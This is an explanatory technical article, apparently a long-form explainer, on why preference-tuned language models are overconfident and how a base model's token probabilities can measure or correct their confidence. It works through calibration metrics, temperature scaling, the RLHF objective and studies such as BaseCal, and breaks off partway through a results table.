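# Using a pretrained base model's probabilities to judge the answers of its preference-tuned version

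## What does it mean to judge one model's answer with another model's probabilities?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing a probability for everything that could come next. Developers usually build a chat model in two phases. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Post-training then turns a copy of the base model into a *tuned model*, which answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training often leaves the tuned model overconfident, meaning that its probabilities are higher than its share of correct answers. The base model's probabilities often match its accuracy more closely. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to use the base model's probabilities as evidence of how far to trust the tuned model's answers.

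This method is appealing mostly because nobody has to mark any answers. The standard fix for overconfidence needs questions with known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that these are slow and expensive to collect in fields like mathematics and medical diagnosis, where marking takes expertise. Questions without known answers accumulate wherever people use a model.

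### Probabilities for tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it.

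This calculation works on any text, whether or not the model wrote it. We can therefore judge one model's answer with another model's probabilities. We feed the second model the question followed by the answer and read off the probability it gives to each token of the answer, given the tokens before it.

A token probability estimates how likely the token is to come next in text like the training data. On a multiple-choice question, this is close to estimating how likely an answer is to be true, because each letter stands for one answer. In free text, "Paris" and "It is Paris" are both right, but the probability is split between them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) therefore distinguishes two notions of calibration for language models, one for predicting the next token and one for answering questions.

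### What post-training changes

The difference between a base and a tuned model is easiest to see in their replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two large models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, adds his dates in office and stops. Llama 3.1 405B Base runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009, the sort of stray text that surrounds such a sentence on the internet.

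Post-training has three main stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses next-token prediction, as pretraining does, but trains the model only on questions with good answers, from which it learns the format. *Preference tuning* works on whole replies. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The third stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), bases the reward on a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, instead of on raters'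 preferences.

The training objective changes after SFT. Pretraining and SFT raise a token's probability according to how often it appears in the data, while RLHF, DPO and RLVR raise it when replies containing it win a comparison or pass a check.

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then a stage for long documents. These three stages produce the base model. SFT, then DPO, then RLVR turn it into Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. A separate branch, RL-Zero, applies RLVR directly to the base model. The team released the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models, so outsiders can compare the probabilities before and after any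 stage. Such releases are far from universal. Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor, has no public base model.

For Olmo 3, the term "base" describes the training objective better than the training data. The base model learns only by predicting text, but its midtraining data deliberately include instructions and reasoning traces to prepare it for post-training, so some of that text already looks like a chat model's output.

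The more a model learns in post-training, the weaker the case for using its base model's probabilities to judge its answers. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, on which post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If that is right, the base model has roughly the same knowledge as the tuned model, and its probabilities are a sensible second check on the tuned model's answers. Lambert now expects this view to hold only for lighter post-training recipes. DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR popular, took about 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, some 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base. By 2026, single experiments on how reinforcement learning scales could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

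### Measuring whether confidence is any good

*Confidence* here means a number from 0 to 1 that comes with an answer and stands for its chance of being correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

so that of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$. The usual substitute, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

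$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Lower is better. The result depends somewhat on the bins: Guo and colleagues use 15, while Luo and colleagues use 10.

The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Again, lower is better. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

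A model can have a perfect ECE while its AUROC is no better than chance. Suppose a model gives ten answers, all with confidence 0.9, and six are correct. Every answer falls in one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.3. There are 24 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and all 24 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. Lowering every confidence to 0.6 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. The last row of the table shows a change that raises the AUROC instead, by giving the six correct answers confidence 0.8 and the four wrong ones 0.3.

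| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 on the correct, 0.3 on the wrong | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1 |

The last row's ECE is nearly as bad as the first's, but the last row is much the best of the three for deciding which answers to use, because any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.8 keeps every correct answer and drops every wrong one. The middle row's confidence matches its average accuracy, but it can't help with that decision because any cut-off keeps all ten answers or none. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies systems that answer only above a confidence threshold, and finds that rescaling confidence does little for them because it seldom changes the order of the answers. So a method that "improves calibration" may not help anyone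 tell good answers from bad ones. The Brier score is a useful addition to ECE because it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but a better Brier score alone does not show which of the two improved.

### Temperature scaling with labels

The standard fix is to divide all the logits by one positive number, the *temperature* $T$, before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities towards $1/K$ each, and a $T$ below 1 pushes the largest towards 1. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that minimises the average negative log probability of the correct option on a held-out set of questions with known answers. If each of the ten questions above had two options, a confidence of 0.9 would correspond to a logit gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The loss is lowest when confidence equals the accuracy of 0.6, a gap of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, so the fitted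 temperature is $2.2/0.41 \approx 5.4$.

Guo and colleagues used this single number to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of images in 100 classes. A more flexible correction, which applies a fitted matrix of about ten thousand weights to the logits, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

The fit does depend on the labels being good and plentiful. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss has a unique minimum as long as the model gets at least one labelled question wrong. If it happens to get them all right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero and the procedure returns total certainty. A small calibration set invites that accident. (One safeguard they mention is to rule out temperatures below 1.)

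Dividing the logits by $T$ never changes which option comes first, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property. Temperature scaling can change the order of *questions* by confidence, but only when they have three or more options. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one question has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second does at a temperature of 3 (0.428 against 0.411). *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar example with four options.

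Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be very rare because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't seem to show that swaps are rare. In their example, the curves cross once, near 1.7, but the order stays reversed at every higher temperature, so the relevant pairs are all those that cross anywhere between 1 and the fitted value. Their experiments are still consistent with their practical conclusion, since temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking.

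All of this applies to a single choice among fixed options. When a model writes a long text, software normally applies the temperature token by token, and the guarantees weaken. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token toy model in which raising the temperature over part of its range makes the output less varied.

### Three uses of the base model

The most direct use of the base model's probabilities is to score the tuned model's answer. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the base model on the question and the tuned model's answer together, and takes the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This replaces the old confidence separately for each answer, so the ranking of answers can change in any way, and AUROC can rise or fall. The answers themselves do not change. Each one requires an extra pass through a second model.

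Alternatively, the base model can stand in for the missing labels when someone fits a temperature. The user keeps the tuned model's own probabilities and picks the $T$ that brings them closest to the base model's on a set of unmarked questions. "Closest" needs a measure, and Luo and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For base probabilities $p_i$ and tuned probabilities $q_i$ it is

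$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If the base model gives two options 0.7 and 0.3 and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.15 (with natural logarithms). It is not a distance in the everyday sense, since swapping the two models gives 0.12. Once the temperature is fixed, the base model has done its work and nobody needs to run it again. But a single temperature inherits the limits just described: it cannot change the tuned model's chosen option, and it can reorder questions only when they have more than two options. A base model that could tell the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly would have almost no way to pass that knowledge on through one shared number.

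The remaining possibility is to combine the two models' logits. A weighted average of logits is the same thing as a normalised geometric mean of probabilities,

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha}\; p_{\text{tuned}}(y)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the base model's weight. Mattei and Loureiro discuss such means (statisticians call them logarithmic pools) as a path between two temperatures of one model, and the algebra carries over to two models with a common vocabulary. Here the answer is in play too. If the tuned model gives option A 0.6 and option B 0.4, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, equal weights produce 0.38 and 0.62, and the combined system answers B. Whether that is welcome depends on which model is right more often when they differ, and post-training usually makes the tuned model the more accurate of the two. A user who wants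 to keep the tuned model's answer can let it choose A as before and use the combined logits only to rate the choice, in which case A goes out with a confidence of 0.38. The ranking of answers by confidence can change either way.

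## Why are the base model's probabilities often better calibrated?

Unlike preference tuning, pretraining penalises a model whenever its probabilities depart from the frequencies in its data. This difference explains much, but not all, of the overconfidence researchers have measured in tuned models, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and in some experiments causes most of the overconfidence.

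### What the log loss rewards

Pretraining minimises the *log loss*. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that sentences of a certain kind continue with token A 60% of the time and with token B otherwise, and that the model gives A a probability of $q$. Its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6\,\ln q - 0.4\,\ln(1-q),$$

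which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. The loss there is 0.673, against 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.984 at $q = 0.9$. With more than two tokens, the average loss is a constant plus the KL divergence between the true frequencies and the model's probabilities, so the best probabilities are still the true frequencies.

If a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one replaces the loss, and A is correct 60% of the time, then a model that answers A with probability $q$ earns $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$ on average. This is highest at $q = 1$. Always answering A makes sense if the aim is to be right as often as possible, because it is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for answering A 60% of the time. But the model's probability for A is then 1, which gives no information about the 60%.

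The log loss also has limits. It measures agreement with text, so if a third of the documents on some question repeat a popular mistake, the loss is lowest when the model gives that mistake a probability of about a third. It is also averaged over an enormous body of data, so a model can score well overall while its probabilities are off for one narrow kind of question. Finally, it applies to tokens rather than to the whole answers that users care about.

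### From tokens to whole answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why calibration still often extends to whole answers. They measure what they call *semantic calibration*. For each question, they sample 50 answers from a model, group the ones that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if these confidences match how often its leading answers are correct.

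Nakkiran and colleagues start from a model that fails this test. Suppose its leading answer is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. Taking some probability away from every wording of that answer would then lower its log loss on those questions. A model that has come close to minimising its loss should have no such easy improvement left. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Such an adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the leading answer by a factor that depends only on the confidence, and then rescales the probabilities.

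Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn, and this improvement is not always easy. A language model writes from left to right, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before the phrasing is determined. This requires an early estimate of how likely its own answer is to end up as Paris, but not of whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration when the training objective was the log loss, the questions resemble the training data, and the model can predict its own spread of answers from the question alone.

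They tested this in more than 650 evaluations, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of open-ended questions, two on trivia and facts and two on mathematics. Each prompt contained five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer with a single word, a full sentence or a chain of reasoning. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the tuned models were overconfident.

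Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were also miscalibrated, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common final answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Miscalibration is expected here under the third condition, because a model can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done yet. To check the condition more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict, from the question alone, how a base model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the base model also tended to be poorly calibrated. That check covered only Qwen2.5 models and questions from one dataset.

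The base model's calibration depends on how people train it as well as on the choice of loss. The image classifiers in the previous section were also trained on log loss, but they were badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on unseen data has begun to rise, because the error rate is still falling. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen data and stop earlier.

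The theorem concerns the spread of the base model's own sampled answers, so it doesn't cover judging a tuned model's answer by the average probability that the base model gives to its tokens.

### What reward training does to the probabilities

RLHF in its standard form maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $p(y)$ for the base model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the tuned model's, $r(y)$ for the reward, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The objective is

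$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)},$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the previous section. To find the best $\pi$, define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log p(y) + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this into $J$, the terms in $p$ cancel and leave

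$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is smallest, which happens at $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal tuned probability is therefore proportional to the base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Here is a question with three possible answers and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Tuned probability |
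|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the base model is calibrated, A is right on 60% of questions like this one. If the rewards follow the same pattern on all of these questions, the tuned model still answers A every time and is still right on 60% of them, but its confidence has risen from 0.60 to 0.83 without any new evidence.

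The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. The rise to 0.83 would be justified if the rewards amounted to evidence that favoured A over B by 2.7 to 1 and A over C by 7.4 to 1. Rewards that track correctness provide some evidence, and a reward that favours B on the questions where B is right will raise accuracy along with confidence. Rewards for tone or length provide little or none, but they move the probabilities just as far as rewards of the same size for correctness. How far the probabilities move also depends on $\beta$, which developers don't normally set with calibration in mind. With the same rewards, a $\beta$ of 5 would raise A only to 0.63, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 would raise it to 0.997.

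The theorem above also applies to reward training. If the base model is calibrated, adding a bonus for whichever answer it already prefers cannot lower its log loss.

A single temperature can undo the change completely in the special case where the reward increases linearly with the logarithm of the base probability. The tuned distribution is then the base distribution raised to a power, which is the same as lowering its temperature. The table closely approximates this case but doesn't match it exactly. Dividing the tuned logits by 2.4 would restore the original odds of A against B, while restoring the odds of B against C would require dividing by 1.9.

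Real training only approximates this optimum. Developers usually start reward training from the SFT model and measure the penalty from there, so $p$ is the SFT model's distribution rather than the pretrained base's. Training stops after a limited number of updates, a single network has to handle every prompt, and some RLVR recipes omit the penalty. DPO uses a different method to aim at the same optimum and misses it for similar reasons. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

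### Before and after tuning

The early evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options, and a few examples in the prompt helped. They were fairly well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The log-loss argument gives least reason to expect good calibration there, and a failure would be consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' account.

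Kadavath and colleagues also tested RLHF versions of these models in what they call a quick experiment. Calibration appeared very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three different tests. This suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities, as in the special case above. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed the same contrast in plots of calibration before and after post-training, and later papers routinely cite the two together.

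In the 2022 experiments, the base models' accuracy and calibration both fell markedly when the experimenters replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Its good calibration seems to have depended on having concrete alternatives to compare.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration more than RLHF did. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, an early open base model, on instructions with good answers worsened its calibration, and more passes over the data worsened it further. Subsequent RLHF added little. The most harmful data came from Alpaca, a collection that GPT-3 generated from 175 seed tasks and whose answers closely resemble one another. Conversations written by thousands of volunteers did less harm. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam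 across 57 subjects, one pass over these conversations even left the model better calibrated than its base, though the advantage disappeared with further training. Training only a small set of added weights on Alpaca also left the model better calibrated than its base.

I think those results are mostly consistent with the log-loss argument, even though SFT uses the log loss. The loss favours calibrated probabilities on data like the training data. Several passes over a few thousand similar instructions can lower the loss on those instructions while raising it on exam questions, much as happens with the image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues explain the results by the diversity of the data, but describe this explanation as mostly intuition.

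He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, took the overconfidence apart. When a model faces a multiple-choice question, it is uncertain about which option is right and also about how to begin its reply. It might start with a letter, or with "Let's think step by step". The probability of a reply is a product of the two:

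$$p(\text{reply}) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{format}) \times p(\text{format}).$$

If a base model starts its answer with a letter only 10% of the time, and picks A in 70% of those cases, the raw probability of A is 0.07. The base models in the study looked underconfident without examples in the prompt because their raw probabilities were lowered in this way. Five examples got them to answer with a letter, and their probabilities were then well calibrated. The tuned models were overconfident with or without examples, so their problem was in how they divided probability among the answers, not in the format.

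He and colleagues then ran controlled training on LLaMA-7B with a toy task, picking the option that matched a given word. They trained some versions only on the answer format and others on the choice of letter. Training the format left calibration on MMLU close to that of the base model with examples in its prompt. Training the choice made the model overconfident on MMLU, most severely with DPO, which shows that overconfidence can spread from the questions in the tuning data to unrelated ones. These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of released models, where many things change at once.

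He et al. found one tuned model, a version of Mistral 7B after SFT, that kept its base model's calibration. Its confidence rose sharply only at the next stage, DPO. Nakkiran et al. later saw the same pattern with open-ended answers. Both studies used the same model lineage, Zephyr, so they provide one example of SFT preserving calibration, observed on two kinds of question.

In a third lineage, OLMo 2, calibration worsens more steadily. Tan and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence in its own short answers on TriviaQA after each stage of post-training. Its ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 for the final model, which had also gone through RLVR. Their plots show the base model closer to perfect calibration than any of the three. DPO and RLVR together added 0.049, less than a quarter of the final error, so here too most of the error was already present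 after SFT. They leave the theoretical explanation for the pattern as an open question.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the most recent systematic comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU and read each model's confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in its usual chat format.

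| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% | 74% |

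Tuning raised the ECE in all six pairs. On average it added 0.131 with the plain prompt, and the chat format added another 0.027, so most of the increase comes from the weights rather than the prompt. In the most extreme case, the tuned Gemma 3 4B has an ECE of 0.42, which is what a model with its 58% accuracy would get by giving every answer full confidence. Although a base model is usually better calibrated than its own tuned version, it may be worse calibrated than the tuned version of a different model. For example, the tuned Llama 3.1 70B with a plain prompt has a lower ECE (0.08) than the base Gemma 3 27B (0.10).

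According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' summary, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes tuned models' poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which tuning concentrates probability on the preferred answer and away from alternatives that may be correct. This fits the formula above well. The paper tests its remedy on four tuned models chosen partly because their calibration was especially poor, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

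### Confidence in words

Overconfidence can appear in a tuned model's wording as well as in its token probabilities, either as a stated percentage or in phrases such as "I'm certain". The confidence expressed in the wording can differ from the token probabilities. For example, a model may assign a probability of 0.99 to every token of "I'm not sure, perhaps Lyon".

Reward models seem to be one cause of overconfident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies, one better than the other, from a standard test of reward models and appended made-up confidence scores. Given two copies of the same good reply, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence copy in 89. For bad replies, the split was 2,598 to 374. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM preferred the good reply to the bad one 2,737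 times to 231. When the good reply had a low confidence score and the bad reply had a high one, it preferred the bad reply 1,754 times to 1,198.

Leng and colleagues tested a DPO model in the same way and found a weaker bias. On the good replies, it favoured the high score 1,780 times and the low score 1,205 times. They also retrained a reward model to favour high stated confidence only on good replies. Using it for reinforcement learning with Llama 3 8B cut the ECE of the stated confidence on grade-school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose slightly. This supports the view that biased rewards cause some of the overconfidence.

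An older reward model had a somewhat different bias. It penalised hedging heavily but did not favour emphasis over plain assertion. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The language models in that study still preferred emphatic wording to hedged wording when the temperature was raised, so the temperature fix for token probabilities does not work for style.

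The chat format also causes what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call "ownership bias". They presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. When the answer appeared as the model's own reply, confidence was higher by an average of 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose from a scale of phrases. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the ECE without retraining. Kadavath and colleagues had noticed a milder, related effect in base models, which were worse at judging their own samples than options written by people.

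Asking a base model for its confidence is no substitute for reading its token probabilities. In the 2026 experiments, the base models' stated percentages were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of between 0.17 and 0.52, though the tuned models' were worse still. The probability of "true" was much better calibrated for some of the base models, but a low ECE can mislead here. The experimenters asked about all four options for each question, and exactly a quarter of the options are correct, so a model that gave 0.25 to everything would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.188, so its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated but gave the user almost no information about which answers were right. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE, 0.03, but its Brier score of 0.099 was possible only because it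 separated right answers from wrong ones.

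## How is the tuned model's answer scored with the base model?

Tan and colleagues call their method of scoring an answer with the base model BaseCal-ReEval. They presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. It has four steps:

1. The tuned model answers the question.
2. The base model receives the same prompt, followed by the tuned model's answer.
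3. At each position in the answer, the user reads the probability that the base model gives to the token the tuned model wrote.
4. The average of these probabilities is the confidence.

For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the confidence is

$$c(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The base model processes the whole sequence in one pass, which takes much less time than generating the answer token by token. But the user has to keep a second model of the same size in memory, which takes another 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

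The prompt matters because a base model only continues text. For factual questions, Tan and colleagues use a prompt with the instruction "Answer the question briefly", five worked examples, the question, and the word "Answer:". The examples make a short phrase the likely continuation, so that uncertainty about the format doesn't lower the score. For multiple-choice questions, they ask for a single letter and again include five examples.

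The average covers all the tokens in the response. Tan and colleagues don't say whether this includes the special token that marks the end of a reply, which can matter a lot when answers are this short. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), which averages a tuned model's own token probabilities, explicitly counts the end token. Suppose the answer is one token with a probability of 0.6. Counting an end token with a probability of 0.95 raises the confidence to 0.78, while counting one with a probability of 0.02 lowers it to 0.31. Such a low probability is quite possible for a base model, because in a list of worked examples an answer usually comes before a line break, not the marker that ends a chat model's turn. This can't have happened on the multiple-choice questions, because halving the confidence would have ruined the good calibration reported below. Anyone reproducing the method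 on free text should first settle whether to count the end token and whether the base model sees the tuned model's chat formatting.

### Turning several probabilities into one number

Suppose the question is who wrote *Brave New World*, the tuned model answers "Aldous Huxley", and each name is one token. The base model gives "Aldous" a probability of 0.5 and "Huxley" a probability of 0.98 after "Aldous". There are three common ways to combine these probabilities. The arithmetic mean, which BaseCal-ReEval uses, is $(0.5 + 0.98)/2 = 0.74$. The product is $0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.49$. The geometric mean is the product raised to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so here it is $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.70$.

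| Token probabilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.5, then 0.98 four times | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 0.05, 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

None of these is by definition the probability that the answer is correct. The product is the probability that the base model would write exactly this sequence of tokens. If the base model gives "Aldous" a probability of only 0.5, most of the rest might go to "George" (for George Orwell), which would indicate uncertainty about the author, or to "Huxley", which is the same answer without the first name. The product is 0.49 in both cases. It also shrinks as answers get longer, even if every token is quite predictable.

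The arithmetic mean, by contrast, is the share of the answer's tokens that the base model would be expected to guess correctly if it guessed each one after seeing the actual tokens before it. Easy tokens therefore raise the score. In the first three rows of the table, the base model is equally unsure about how the answer starts, but the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.88 as the name gets longer. In the last row, the base model gives the first name a very low probability, but the mean is still 0.52 because the surname follows so predictably from it. A two-token answer with a predictable second token can't have a mean much below 0.5.

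The gap between the mean and the product of the token probabilities also widens as the answer gets longer. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product for a $T$-token answer cannot exceed the mean raised to the power $T$. If a ten-token answer has a mean of 0.9, the product is at most $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. *GLOBE* (2026) uses this bound in work on stopping a model's reasoning early.

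The geometric mean also corrects for length, but it is more sensitive to a single improbable token. If one probability is close to zero, the geometric mean is close to zero, whatever the others are. This sensitivity is useful if the improbable token is a wrong date, but harmful if it is an unusual but acceptable word.

Experiments on tuned models' own probabilities don't consistently favour either average. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on long mathematical solutions. The geometric mean had an average AUROC of 0.738 and the arithmetic mean 0.727, and both were badly overconfident. The choice mattered much more in *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), which scores a response by its least certain pair of neighbouring words. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean within pairs reduced AUROC by about 20 percentage points on 899 responses from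 RAGTruth, a test of whether models stick to their source documents.

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) argues for the geometric mean because it keeps answers of different lengths comparable when scored by log probability. This supports using it to compare sequences, but it doesn't make the result a probability of being right. The paper also reports that using only the least likely token made ordinary language models severely underconfident, with an ECE of up to 0.567.

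Following earlier work, Tan and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean to limit the effect of answer length. Whether the mean matches accuracy has to be tested, and the result can vary between sets of questions.

### Results on short answers

Tan and colleagues tested three tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B) on five datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, while the questions in Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from search queries. SQuAD's questions were originally about Wikipedia passages, but the prompt leaves the passages out. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. Test sets ranged from about 2,000 questions for WebQuestions to 14,000 for MMLU.

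On the four free-text datasets, another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each answer matched the reference. The researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand and disagreed with one. One disagreement in 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, which is too low to explain the large differences in the results.

The table gives the ECE on each dataset, averaged over the three models. The last column is ordinary temperature scaling with labels.

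| Dataset | Tuned model's own average probability | Base model's average probability | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
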